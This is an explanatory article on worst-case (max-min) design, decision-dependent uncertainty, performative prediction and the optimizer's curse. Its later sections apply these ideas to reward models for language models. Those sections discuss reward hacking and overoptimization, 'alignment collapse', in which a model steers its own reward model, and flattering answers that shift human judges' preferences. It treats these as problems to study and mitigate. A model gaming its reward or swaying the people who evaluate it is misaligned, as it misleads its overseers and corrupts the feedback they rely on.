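# Nature as adversary and the optimizer's own selection pressure in worst-case design

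## What is worst-case design, and who is its adversary?

Worst-case design is a method for choosing when some of the relevant facts are unknown. The designer decides which possibilities to guard against, works out how badly each option could turn out across them, and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Structural engineers apply it to bridges, investors to portfolios, and firms to stock and deliveries. Its mathematics is studied mainly in robust optimization, a branch of operations research that grew quickly from the late 1990s. In recent years, AI researchers have applied the same rule to uncertainty about what an AI system should aim at.

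Textbooks often describe worst-case design as a game against an opponent called Nature, who picks the worst possibility after the designer has chosen. This opponent is imaginary, a device for organising the calculation.

### A planning problem with one unknown cost

A delivery firm has agreed to carry 100 loads for 20 euros each. It can hand a load to a subcontractor, who charges 12 euros, or carry it in its own trucks at a cost of u euros, which depends mostly on the price of fuel. The firm's estimate of u is 10. If it carries x loads itself, its profit is

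f(x, u) = 2,000 − ux − 12(100 − x) = 800 + (12 − u)x.

By the estimate, each load the firm carries in its own trucks adds 2 euros, so it carries all 100 and expects to earn 1,000 euros.

Past fuel bills, however, are consistent with any u from 7 to 15. That interval is the firm's uncertainty set, U, the set of parameter values it wants protection against.

| Plan | Profit if u = 7 | Profit if u = 10 | Profit if u = 15 | Lowest profit over U |
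|---|---|---|---|---|
| All loads in own trucks | 1,300 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Half and half | 1,050 | 900 | 650 | 650 |
| All loads to the subcontractor | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

The max-min rule ranks options by their lowest score over the set. Under this rule, the firm gives every load to the subcontractor and is sure of 800 euros. The choice depends only on the upper end of the interval and changes when that end passes 12. If the firm had assumed that u was between 8.5 and 11.5, its own trucks would have earned at least 850 euros and it would have used them. Lowering the other end of the interval would not change the plan, even if fuel were free in the best case.

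### Nature moves second

For any collection of options X and any uncertainty set U, the rule is

max over x in X of min over u in U of f(x, u).

The formula's inner step finds, for each option x, the lowest score that any member of U gives it. Decision theorists call this score the option's security level. The outer step then chooses the option with the highest security level.

In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich details the game version, in which the decision maker moves first and Nature replies with the worst state for that move. In one of his examples, the first option yields 2 in the first state and 3 in the second, while the second option yields 4 and 1. Moving first, the decision maker compares the options' security levels, or worst payoffs, of 2 and 1, takes the first option and gets 2. A decision maker who could wait for Nature's move would choose the second option in the first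 state, for 4, and the first option in the second state, for 3. Moving first therefore lowers the guaranteed payoff from 3 to 2. The solution is also unstable in the game theorist's sense, since a decision maker who knew that Nature had settled on the first state would switch options. The max-min rule does not require stability, because the decision maker never gets a second move.

Sniedovich describes Nature as a personification of the decision maker's own uncertainty, so it has no interests in the game. The decision maker knows only that the true state is in the set, and does not treat any state as more likely than another. In the delivery problem, the fuel market plays the role of Nature, and its prices are set without knowledge of the firm.

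The statistician Abraham Wald brought the model into decision theory in work published between 1939 and 1950. Sniedovich traces its arithmetic to eighteenth-century error analysis, where Euler used a rudimentary form of it and Johann Heinrich Lambert proposed adjusting land surveys to make the largest remaining error as small as possible. Lambert admitted he did not know how to do this in general.

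Computational difficulty held the idea back in optimization too. Allen Soyster applied it to linear programs (problems with a linear objective and linear constraints) in 1973. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) reports that the field then neglected it until the late 1990s. The usual alternative was stochastic programming, which puts a probability distribution on the unknowns and optimizes the average. Its results can be sensitive to errors in that distribution, a form of what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2011) credits the revival to Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski, to Laurent El Ghaoui and his co-authors, and to faster computers and algorithms.

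*Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, considers constraints that a design must never break. Their motivating example is a bridge, where a small change in the forces can cause violent displacements. They replace the uncertain problem with a "robust counterpart", in which a plan is feasible only if it meets the constraints for every value of the data in the uncertainty set. The method needs no probability model of the data, though one may help define the set.

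### Three shapes for the set

An interval is the natural uncertainty set for a single unknown. With many unknowns, the designer has to decide which combinations of unfavorable values to guard against, and that decision determines the shape of the set.

Suppose a building project has 100 cost items, and each can cost up to 1,000 euros more or less than estimated. The overrun on item i, in thousands of euros, is zᵢ, which lies between −1 and 1. How large a reserve does the project need?

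| Set | Which overruns it allows | Nature's worst choice | Reserve (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Each zᵢ anywhere from −1 to 1 | All 100 items at +1 | 100,000 |
| Ellipsoid of radius 3 | The squares of the zᵢ add up to at most 9 | All 100 items at +0.3 | 30,000 |
| Budget set with Γ = 30 | At most 30 items differ from their estimates | 30 items at +1 | 30,000 |

The box is the simplest set, but it sacrifices the most performance. Soyster's model used it, assuming that every coefficient takes its worst value. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski judged the model "extremely conservative" because the coefficients of a real problem rarely all reach their worst values together. They preferred an ellipsoid, which cuts off the corners of the box, where all the coefficients are at their worst. An ellipsoid also takes little data to describe, can approximate many more complicated sets, and turns a linear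 program into a type of problem that solvers handle at large scale.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed the budget set. The designer picks a number Γ, the budget of uncertainty, and protects the plan against every case in which at most Γ coefficients differ from their estimates. The plan is the one for the estimates when Γ = 0 and the one for the box when Γ = 100. A linear program with this protection is still a linear program, which has done much to make the budget set popular.

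### The price of robustness

Protecting against the worst case can reduce profit. If fuel turns out to be 10 euros, the delivery firm earns 800 euros instead of 1,000. Bertsimas and Sim called this kind of loss the price of robustness, and it can be very large. Sniedovich gives an example with four options and ten scenarios. One option yields 3 in every scenario, while each of the others averages about 450 but yields 0, 1 or 2 in its single worst scenario. The max-min rule selects the option that always yields 3. Compared with the option whose worst result is 2, it yields 1 more in the worst case and about 447 less on average.

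The budget set makes the price adjustable, and Bertsimas and Sim proved how much safety each setting buys. Take a constraint with n uncertain coefficients. Assume that the coefficients vary independently, and that each is distributed symmetrically around its estimate within fixed limits. If a plan satisfies the constraint for every member of the budget set, then the constraint fails with probability at most

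exp(−Γ²/2n).

For the building project, n = 100 and Γ = 30, so the bound is exp(−900/200) = exp(−4.5), or about 1.1%. The manager can cut the reserve from 100,000 euros to 30,000 and still run a risk of at most 1.1% of overspending. (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski have a matching bound for ellipsoids, exp(−radius²/2), and at radius 3 it gives the same 1.1%.)

When all items have equal limits, as here, the proof is short. Let S be the sum of the zᵢ. By Markov's inequality, for any positive number θ, the probability that S exceeds Γ is at most exp(−θΓ) times the average of exp(θS). Because the zᵢ are independent, that average is a product of n factors, one for each item. Each factor is at most exp(θ²/2), because each zᵢ is symmetric and lies between −1 and 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(nθ²/2 − θΓ), which is smallest at θ = Γ/n. Substituting that value gives the bound.

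The saving comes from overruns and underruns that offset one another, and it grows with the number of items. Holding the risk at 1.1% requires Γ to be three times the square root of n. That is 30 items out of 100 and 300 out of 10,000, but about 9.5 out of 10, so a project with ten items saves almost nothing compared with the box. The saving depends even more on the items being independent. If the price of steel pushed all 100 items to their upper or lower limits together, with equal chances, the project with a reserve of 30,000 euros would overspend half the time.

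Nearly all of the 100 items will miss their estimates, so the true costs will almost never lie inside a budget set that lets only 30 of them vary. The plan still holds up because only the total matters. Containment, the condition that the true parameter lies in the set, is sufficient for safety but not necessary here.

How much performance a designer gives up for robustness depends on how far the data can be trusted. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis tested this with portfolios of ten stock and bond indices and 300 months of past returns. When future returns followed the historical distribution exactly, a stochastic program that assumed that distribution did best, but its largest advantage over portfolios built on an ellipsoidal set was a probability of loss about 2 to 3% lower. When they perturbed the returns by up to 2%, at least one of the robust portfolios always beat it. The portfolios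 built on the budget set looked overcautious on the original data and hardly changed with the noise. The test used only one random draw of the noise, though they call the result typical. An earlier version of the survey, *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2007), reports simulations of stock ordering in which the planner knew only the mean and variance of demand. As demand became more variable, the robust policy outperformed standard dynamic programming by 10 to 13%.

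### From unknown parameters to unknown values

The set can contain numbers, probability distributions, or goals. In distributionally robust optimization, which Kuhn and colleagues survey, its members are probability distributions, and the inner minimization or maximization is called "nature's subproblem".

A value function v gives every option x a score, v(x), for how good that option is. The delivery firm knew its value function, which was profit, and was unsure of a cost. Now let the value function be the unknown. Call the true one v*, and call the set of value functions that nobody has ruled out as the true one the admissible set, V. The max-min rule becomes

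max over x in X of min over v in V of v(x).

Economists and operations researchers arrived at this formula by trying to advise a person whose attitude to risk they know only in part. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, Armbruster and Delage consider every utility function that fits what the person has revealed, such as a preference for one lottery over another or a general aversion to risk, and choose the option whose worst case across those functions is best. In *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) build the set V of possible utility functions by asking the person to pick between a gamble and a sure payment. Each answer rules out the functions that would have ranked the two the other way, and the next question aims to cut the remaining set where it is widest.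 After only a few answers, V is still large and the max-min choice can be far too cautious.

AI researchers have applied the formula to reward models. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model is trained to score well with the reward model. A reward model is an estimated value function, and estimates differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random starting point of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. One of their training rules gives each answer the lowest of the five scores, so V has five members.

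*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses an infinite set. The designer has a proxy reward, which is a stand-in for the true reward that they can write down, and a reference policy, which is an existing way of behaving. V contains every reward function that has a chosen correlation r with the proxy across the situations that the reference policy encounters. A designer who trusts the proxy sets r high, since a lower r lets Nature choose reward functions that differ more from the proxy.

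Moral disagreement can also supply an admissible set. For example, a health service choosing among three spending plans may be unable to settle whether it should save the most years of life, put the worst-off patients first, or treat all regions equally.

| Plan | Most life-years | Worst-off first | Equal regions | Lowest score over V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
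| C | 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

The max-min rule selects plan B, although it scores highest under none of the moral views. The delivery firm could compare profits in euros whatever fuel cost, but moral views have no common unit. Tripling every score in the "worst-off first" column leaves that view's ranking of the plans unchanged, but plan A's lowest score becomes 6 against plan B's 5, so the rule switches to A. Anyone who takes a minimum over value functions therefore has to put them on one scale first. Zhang and colleagues set every utility function to 0 at the worst outcome and 1 at the best, while Liu and colleagues give all the rewards in their set the same mean and the same spread under the reference policy. Both scalings are conventions, and the rule may choose differently under another one.

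The two versions of the rule have the same form, because if we label each member of V with a letter u and write f(x, u) for the score it gives to x, the formula for value functions becomes the formula for parameters. The situations they describe are less alike. The firm's fuel cost is a single number that the market sets without regard to the firm's plans, and the firm can calculate how much a mistake about it changes each plan's profit. A value function scores every option an AI system could come up with, including options nobody has examined, and the system searches those options for high scores. Does a rule that guards against an imaginary opponent confined to a set also guard against errors that the designer's own search may find?

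## What does treating Nature as the adversary assume?

If the delivery firm carries half its loads in its own trucks, it can promise its bank a profit of at least 650 euros, because that is the plan's lowest profit at any cost between 7 and 15 euros a load. The promise depends on four assumptions about Nature, each of which saves the designer some work.

Nature stays inside a set that the designer fixed in advance. Write u* for the true cost. If u* belongs to U, then for every plan x

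f(x, u*) ≥ min over u in U of f(x, u).

The inequality requires no probabilities and holds for all plans at once, so the firm could compare a million plans and choose the one that looked best without weakening its guarantee.

Nature also has no aims, so the firm can publish its plan and use old fuel bills as a guide to new ones. A designer can leave out combinations of bad luck that are too unlikely to matter, as the manager of the building project did when cutting the reserve. That would be unsafe against a saboteur, who could push all 100 costs up together.

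Treating Nature as the adversary assumes that the true parameter is the same whichever plan the designer chooses. One uncertainty set then applies to every plan, and bills from last year's plan are evidence about this year's bills. The designer can finish estimating before starting to optimize.

Finally, the designer knows the payoff formula and is unsure only of the numbers that go into it. If the firm is wrong about u by 1 euro, its profit forecast is wrong by exactly x euros. When the value function is unknown, the formula itself is in doubt, so the designer can't use it to calculate how much a given error would change the forecast.

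### Wiener's two devils

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener considers what it means for Nature to have no aims. He describes the scientist as playing against disorder and asks which of two devils the scientist is playing. The Manichaean devil wants to win, so he bluffs, keeps his policy secret, and changes it when he sees that someone has begun to work it out. The Augustinian devil is only the absence of order, "not a power in itself, but the measure of our own weakness". Uncovering him may take all the scientist's skill, but once uncovered he does not change his behavior to cause fresh confusion.

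The two devils require different habits. A physicist can keep repeating an experiment, because nature will not learn the physicist's methods and adapt to them, and one good day can make up for many bad ones. A chess player who makes a single mistake faces an opponent ready to exploit it. Wiener concluded that success in science depends on a person's best moments, while success in chess depends on the worst ones. He admitted that carelessness had spoiled his own chess but not his science. He also thought that scientists were easy to dupe in war and politics because they were used to an honorable enemy.

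Nature in worst-case design resembles both devils. The uncertainty is Augustinian, since fuel prices don't move in order to harm the firm. But the calculation treats Nature as Manichaean by assuming the worst outcome in U for whichever option the firm chooses. The max-min rule is therefore very cautious about everything inside U but makes no provision for anything outside it, such as a cost of 16 euros when the set ends at 15.

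### Storms and attackers

The best way to divide a limited budget among several sites depends on whether the threat is chance or a strategic attacker. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved both cases for linear impact functions, under which every euro spent at a site reduces the damage there by the same amount. The best policy against chance concentrates the money on the sites where it reduces damage most, while the best policy against an attacker spreads the money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing a budget in proportion.

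A planner has 10 million euros to protect a port and a depot. A hit would cost 100 million euros at the unprotected port and 80 million at the unprotected depot. Each million spent at either site reduces the damage there by 5 million. In any year, a storm has a 10% chance of hitting the port and a 20% chance of hitting the depot.

Against storms, each million euros spent saves an average of 0.5 million a year at the port and 1 million at the depot, so all the money should go to the depot. An attacker who can strike once will look at the defenses and hit whichever site would suffer more. The defender then does best by dividing the money so that a strike would cause the same loss at either site. If *a* is the amount spent on the port, in millions of euros, this means 100 − 5*a* = 80 − 5(10 − *a*), so the port gets 7 million and the depot gets 3 million.

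| Spending on port and depot (millions) | Damage if port is hit | Damage if depot is hit | Average storm damage per year | Damage from one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 100 | 30 | 16 | 100 |
| 5.6 and 4.4, in proportion to value | 72 | 58 | 18.8 | 72 |
| 7 and 3 | 65 | 65 | 19.5 | 65 |

The plan for the attacker is also the max-min plan for an uncertainty set with two members, "port hit" and "depot hit". If a planner used the max-min rule for storms, the worst case would improve, but damage would rise by 3.5 million euros a year. Planning for an attacker with storm statistics would leave the port unprotected. Even after a long record of attacks on the depot, an attacker who saw where the money had gone could switch to the port.

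An attacker can also decide how hard to try. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, built a model in which the probability of damage from a natural disaster depends only on the defender's spending, while the probability of damage from an attack depends on both the defender's spending and the attacker's effort. If the attacker moves after seeing the defenses, more spending may lead the attacker to try harder, to make up for worse odds, or to try less hard, because attacking has become less profitable. The same spending can therefore buy more or less protection than it would against an opponent whose effort never changed. The defender may also gain by moving first, since visible defenses can deter an attacker. Nature expends no effort and cannot be deterred, and in Sniedovich's game against it, moving first only lowered the guaranteed payoff.

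### Three meanings of "adversary"

In worst-case design for AI, "adversary" can mean the inner minimization, a strategic opponent, or the selection pressure of the designer's own search. Each violates different assumptions.

The inner minimization is a step in a formula that the designer writes by relying on all four assumptions, so it violates none of them.

A strategic opponent has aims and usually sees the chosen option before acting, so the parameter comes to depend on the option. The opponent may also push the parameter outside the assumed set. For example, a competitor who learned that the firm could survive fuel costs of up to 15 euros would have a reason to try to raise them to 16.

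Selection pressure comes from the outer maximization, the step that chooses the designer's option. It has no aims, and the true value function v* does not change in response to it. The max-min rule assumes that the set V contains v*, and selection pressure can make a violation of that assumption more harmful. Suppose V has two members, both correct about 999 of 1,000 options, whose true scores are at most 7. They score the remaining option 8 and 9, but its true score is 1. A random choice would pick this option once in a thousand tries on average. The max-min rule picks it every time, because its lowest score, 8, is higher than any other option's. A designer who checked V on 100 options drawn at random would have a 90% chance of finding no errors.

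Because v* is not in V here, the guarantee no longer holds for any of the million plans it covered. In Wiener's terms this devil is Augustinian, because it has no policy to hide and no wish to win. The designer is still in the chess player's position, since one careless score among a thousand decides the outcome.

### When the choice changes the facts

The assumption that the parameter does not depend on the option can fail even without an opponent or a scoring error. Suppose the delivery firm buys enough of the town's diesel to affect the price, so that its worst-case cost per load is 11 + 0.04x euros when it carries x loads itself. It now carries 20 loads, and its bills show costs of up to 11.80 euros per load. If the firm treats that limit as fixed, the max-min choice is to carry all 100 loads in its own trucks, for a calculated minimum profit of 820 euros. But carrying 100 loads raises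 the limit to 15 euros, which reduces the minimum profit to 500 euros.

The firm can repair the rule by giving each option its own uncertainty set, U(x):

max over x in X of min over u in U(x) of f(x, u).

Sniedovich considers this a legitimate and useful extension of Wald's model. Nature moves second, so the decision maker's move can determine which states Nature can choose from. For the firm, the lowest profit becomes 800 + x − 0.04x², which is greatest at 12 or 13 loads, guaranteeing about 806 euros.

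Researchers call U(x) a decision-dependent uncertainty set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) lists several early uses from the 2010s. In one, programmers assign segments of a program to different processors, and the order of execution is uncertain and depends on the assignment.

Nohadani and Sharma (2016) point out in *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* that robust optimization normally takes its uncertainty sets as given, although many decisions affect the uncertainty. Some reduce it, as when a doctor orders another test before choosing a treatment. Their worked example is a traveler looking for the shortest route through a small network of roads. Any road can turn out up to 50% longer than its nominal length, but the total stretch is limited to the equivalent of one road at its maximum. The nominally shortest route is 95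 units long and could stretch to 127. An ordinary robust plan takes a route with a nominal length of 97.4 and a worst case of 110.15. If the traveler can secure one road in advance, so that it stretches by at most 10%, the best choice is to take a third route and secure its longest road. That route has a nominal length of 95.3 and a worst case of 108.1, both lower than under the ordinary robust plan.

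Such problems can be much harder to solve. A linear program with an ordinary polyhedral uncertainty set (one with flat sides) stays easy for a computer. Nohadani and Sharma proved that the problem becomes NP-complete when the sides can shift with the decision, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

### Predictions that alter what they predict

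Machine learning also has a theory of choices that change the facts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy it was about. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes a click more likely. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, it sends drivers there and the road fills up.

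In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model with the lowest average error on a fixed distribution of data. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model in use. The distribution map D(θ) gives the data that people will produce once a model with settings θ is deployed. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error after being deployed itself. A model can have one property without the other. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data there give no reason to change the model.

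Suppose the delivery firm recalculates its plan every month from the latest fuel costs, treating the upper limit as fixed. After a month with 100 loads in its own trucks, the limit is 15 euros, so it gives all the loads to the subcontractor. After a month with none, the limit is 11 euros, so it takes them all back, and the cycle repeats forever. At exactly 25 loads, the limit is 12 euros, the same as the subcontractor's price, so the firm sees no reason to change. This stable plan guarantees 800 euros. The optimal plan guarantees 806, but the firm would never find it by recalculating from the costs it had just paid.

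Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β measures how strongly the loss gradient responds to a change in the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. With a ratio of one half, ten rounds leave at most about a thousandth of the original distance. The firm's profit is linear in x once the limit is fixed, so it has no curvature to keep the plan stable, and the plan jumps from one extreme to the other.

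A platform can also get better at prediction either by learning what its users like or by steering them toward behavior that matches its predictions. Error rates measured after deployment combine the two effects, so a falling rate does not show which one occurred.

### What it costs to ignore the response

Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, tested how much a designer loses by assuming that the ambiguity set, the set of probability distributions a design guards against, doesn't depend on the designer's decisions. They used the newsvendor problem, in which a seller chooses stock levels before knowing demand, and had the seller also set the prices of three products. Both of the models they compared guard against every distribution of demand whose mean and spread lie near an estimate. In the decision-dependent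 model, the estimate changes with the prices. When a product's price rises, it sells less, while similar products sell more and their demand becomes steadier. In the decision-independent model, the estimate is fixed.

Rahimian and Mehrotra generated 25 training samples of 100 demand scenarios each, computed a plan from every sample with both models, and tested the plans on 30 sets of 500 scenarios. The decision-dependent plans cost up to 11% less on the test data. They also reduced post-decision disappointment, the amount by which a plan's actual cost exceeds its predicted cost, by up to 65%. The gap widened as prices had a stronger effect on average demand, but it hardly changed with the effect of prices on the spread of demand. The decision-dependent plans tended to look more expensive on the training data, so a seller comparing the two there might well have picked the worse one.

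These numbers are on the high side for two reasons. The charts plot the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for each difference, so the central estimates are lower. More importantly, demand in the test responded to prices by the same formula that the decision-dependent model used. The experiment therefore measures the value of knowing how demand responds, and a seller who had to guess the response could expect a smaller benefit.

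The better plans took 2 to 25 times as long to compute on medium and large problems. The decision-independent model needed less than a minute on average. With three products and 5,000 scenarios, the decision-dependent model took more than 20 minutes with an algorithm designed for it, and a commercial solver did not finish any of the test problems within an hour.

### When an AI system's choices change the feedback

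An admissible set of value functions usually comes from human feedback, which an AI system's choices can affect. Those choices determine which options people get to judge, and they may change how people judge them. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) identifies the same loop in language-model systems that help produce their own training data, where each update to the model can alter the data for later updates.

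In a common training method, the language model affects which answers people judge. A reward model trained once on human comparisons becomes unreliable as the language model's answers move away from the ones people compared, so developers often collect comparisons of its latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats this as a game in which the language model moves first and the reward model responds. A change to the language model directly affects its score under the current reward model and indirectly affects what the reward model will learn next. The paper calls the indirect effect parameter steering, and standard training methods leave it out.

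The mathematics is simplest when people score single answers and the reward model learns by minimizing squared error. Let r(x) be the reward model's score for answer x, and v*(x) its true value. Taking both effects into account amounts to training the language model on the reward

r(x) − k(x)·(r(x) − v*(x)),

where k(x) measures how much retraining on x would shift the scores of the answers that the language model typically gives. Suppose that an answer is worth 2 and scores 8, and that k is 0.5. Its effective reward is then 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 5, because honest feedback on that answer would bring later scores down. Standard training uses the full 8 and pushes the language model toward more answers of the same kind.

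Gauthier and colleagues found that retraining can entrench the mistake instead of correcting it, an outcome they call alignment collapse. The language model produces poor answers with high scores, and the feedback on those answers reinforces the errors behind the scores. In their experiments with small networks, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Relying on comparisons between pairs of answers can also entrench the mistake. If every answer flatters the user, people's choices between two answers don't show whether they would prefer a plain one. Restoring the missing term prevented the collapse in simulations and in training Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with about a billion parameters.

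The analysis assumes that the true quality of answers is fixed and that feedback is an honest measure of it. If answers can also sway the people who judge them, looking ahead is no longer a safeguard, because the steering term gives a bonus to any answer that makes the reward model overrate similar answers later.

In a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that interacting with a biased AI system made people's own judgments more biased, and significantly more so than interacting with other people did. None of the experiments involved training a reward model, so they show that human judgments can shift but not how much they shift in practice.

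In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated an image generator that produced pictures from ten classes over many rounds. In each round, simulated users selected the pictures they preferred, the generator trained on the selection, and the users' preferences then moved slightly toward what the generator was producing. When the users started out preferring airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they started out preferring cats, cats became dominant instead. Selection was the main cause, since the same lock-in occurred whether preferences drifted quickly or slowly. Wei and colleagues also proved that, without fresh outside data, any single type of picture can be a resting point, at which the generator makes nothing else and the users like nothing better. Users surveyed at that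 point would find no fault with the generator, because their preferences would have drifted to match its output.

Unlike the delivery firm, a designer who builds V from such answers faces the question of whether the drift has changed v* or only people's reports of it. If people come to prefer flattery after months with a flattering assistant, their answers look the same in either case. If v* has not changed, a single swayed answer is enough to remove it from V under the elicitation method of Zhang and colleagues. Further questions only narrow the remaining set, whose functions agree with one another more and more but all overrate flattery.

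## How does a search select for errors when nobody opposes it?

Even when people answer honestly, their preferences do not drift, and a designer's estimates of the options are right on average, a search for the highest estimate will tend to return an option worth less than its estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper about decision analysts, who estimate the value of each option and recommend the highest. Economists already knew of a related effect in auctions, where the highest bid for an item worth the same to every bidder usually comes from someone who has overestimated it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) treats both as cases of regression to the mean, and warns that even a highly accurate model leaves errors for an optimizer to exploit.

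### Unbiased estimates and a biased winner

Let s(x) be the estimated value of option x and v*(x) its true value. The estimates are unbiased, so the error s(x) − v*(x) averages zero for any option named in advance. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then s(a) ≥ s(b), because the search chose a, and v*(a) ≤ v*(b), because b is best. It follows that

s(a) − v*(a) ≥ s(b) − v*(b).

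The right-hand side averages zero because b depends only on the true values. The left-hand side is the designer's disappointment, which therefore averages zero or more. The average is exactly zero only if a and b are always the same option.

The effect is largest when all the options are equally good, because the errors alone decide which one wins. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives the distribution of the winning estimate. If each estimate falls below y with probability F(y), the largest of n independent estimates falls below y with probability F(y)ⁿ. A normal error exceeds three standard deviations about once in 740 tries, but the largest of 1,000 such errors exceeds it 74% of the time.

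The average overestimate depends on the number of options and on how often very large errors occur. The last column uses a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), scaled to the same standard deviation as the normal one.

| Equally good options | Overestimate with normal errors (standard deviations) | Overestimate with heavy-tailed errors (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
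| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 81 |

Normal and heavy-tailed errors cause equally large overestimates in a search over ten options. Going from a thousand options to a million adds less than two standard deviations to the overestimate when errors are normal, but multiplies it by ten when they are heavy-tailed.

Heavy tails also limit what a search can gain when the options differ in quality. If true values and errors are independent, normal and equally spread out, on average half of a very high score is genuine. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, a very high score nearly always comes from a large error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this for language models that are penalized for departing from their original behavior. Relaxing the penalty can raise true value without limit if the errors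 are light-tailed, but if they are heavy-tailed, some models get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The reward models tested in the paper looked light-tailed, though Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may not be.

Differences between the options' true values reduce the optimizer's curse, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. They simulated three options whose true values were a fixed distance apart and whose estimates had a standard deviation of 1. Their 2007 correction fixed an error in the simulation. At a distance of 1, the average disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At a distance of 3, the average disappointment is 0.07.

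Errors do less harm when they move all the estimates together. Ben-Haim reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler in which two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. The higher estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only half the time if they always match. When they match, the average disappointment is zero.

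The number of independent errors therefore matters more than the number of options. Suppose the delivery firm's own trucks really cost 12 euros a load, the same as the subcontractor, but the firm is equally likely to estimate their cost at 9 or 15. If it estimates 9, it carries all 100 loads itself, expects to earn 1,100 euros and earns 800. If it estimates 15, it uses the subcontractor, and both expects and earns 800. The average disappointment is 150 euros, whether the firm compares two plans or a million, because all the plans share one error.

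Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate toward the mean by a calculated amount. Suppose that true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. Among 1,000 options, the highest estimate averages 4.6 above the mean, but that option's true value averages only 2.3 above it. Moving every estimate halfway toward the mean removes the bias. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that such Bayesian estimates produce no disappointment on average, provided that the assumed distribution of true values is correct. The assumed size of the errors matters as well. A designer who thought the errors were half their real size would lower the highest estimate only to 3.7, which is still 1.4 too high.

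### A guarantee for each option can fail for the winner

The max-min rule sounds like protection against overestimates, but whether it protects the designer depends on where the lowest scores come from.

Suppose 1,000 options are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. Subtracting 1.96 from an estimate gives a lower limit that, for any option named in advance, lies below the true value 97.5% of the time. A designer might treat each limit as that option's worst case and choose the option with the highest limit. Since every limit is 1.96 below its estimate, this selects the option with the highest estimate, which averages 3.24. The supposed worst case is therefore 1.28 above the true value on average.

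About 25 of the 1,000 limits are too high, and the rule picks the highest limit. The selected option's limit is valid only if all 1,000 are valid, which has probability 0.975¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 100 billion.

The designer can instead require all the limits to hold at once. If each limit has a 0.025/1,000 chance of failing, the chance that any of them fails is at most 2.5%. The selected option is one of the 1,000, so its limit holds with at least 97.5% probability however the search found it. This guarantee requires a wider margin below each estimate.

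| Options covered at once | Margin with normal errors (standard deviations) | Margin with heavy-tailed errors (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.45 | 204 |

If errors are normal, the extra margin needed stays manageable even in enormous searches, but if they are heavy-tailed, the margin for a million options would be larger than most of the real differences between them. A designer who checked only one option would need a slightly smaller margin for heavy-tailed errors than for normal ones.

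The delivery firm needs no wider margin, because its guarantee for every plan depends on a single event, u* ≤ 15. Whether V contains v* is also a single event, but a much more demanding one, because v* assigns a value to every option. If a designer builds V from separate 97.5% limits on 1,000 options with independent errors, V almost certainly excludes v*.

With language models, even listing the options that a guarantee should cover is hard. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that classical ranking methods give confidence intervals for a fixed collection of items, whereas a language model keeps generating new responses. A 97.5% confidence limit on the score of each response in a test set covers none of the new responses that training may later produce.

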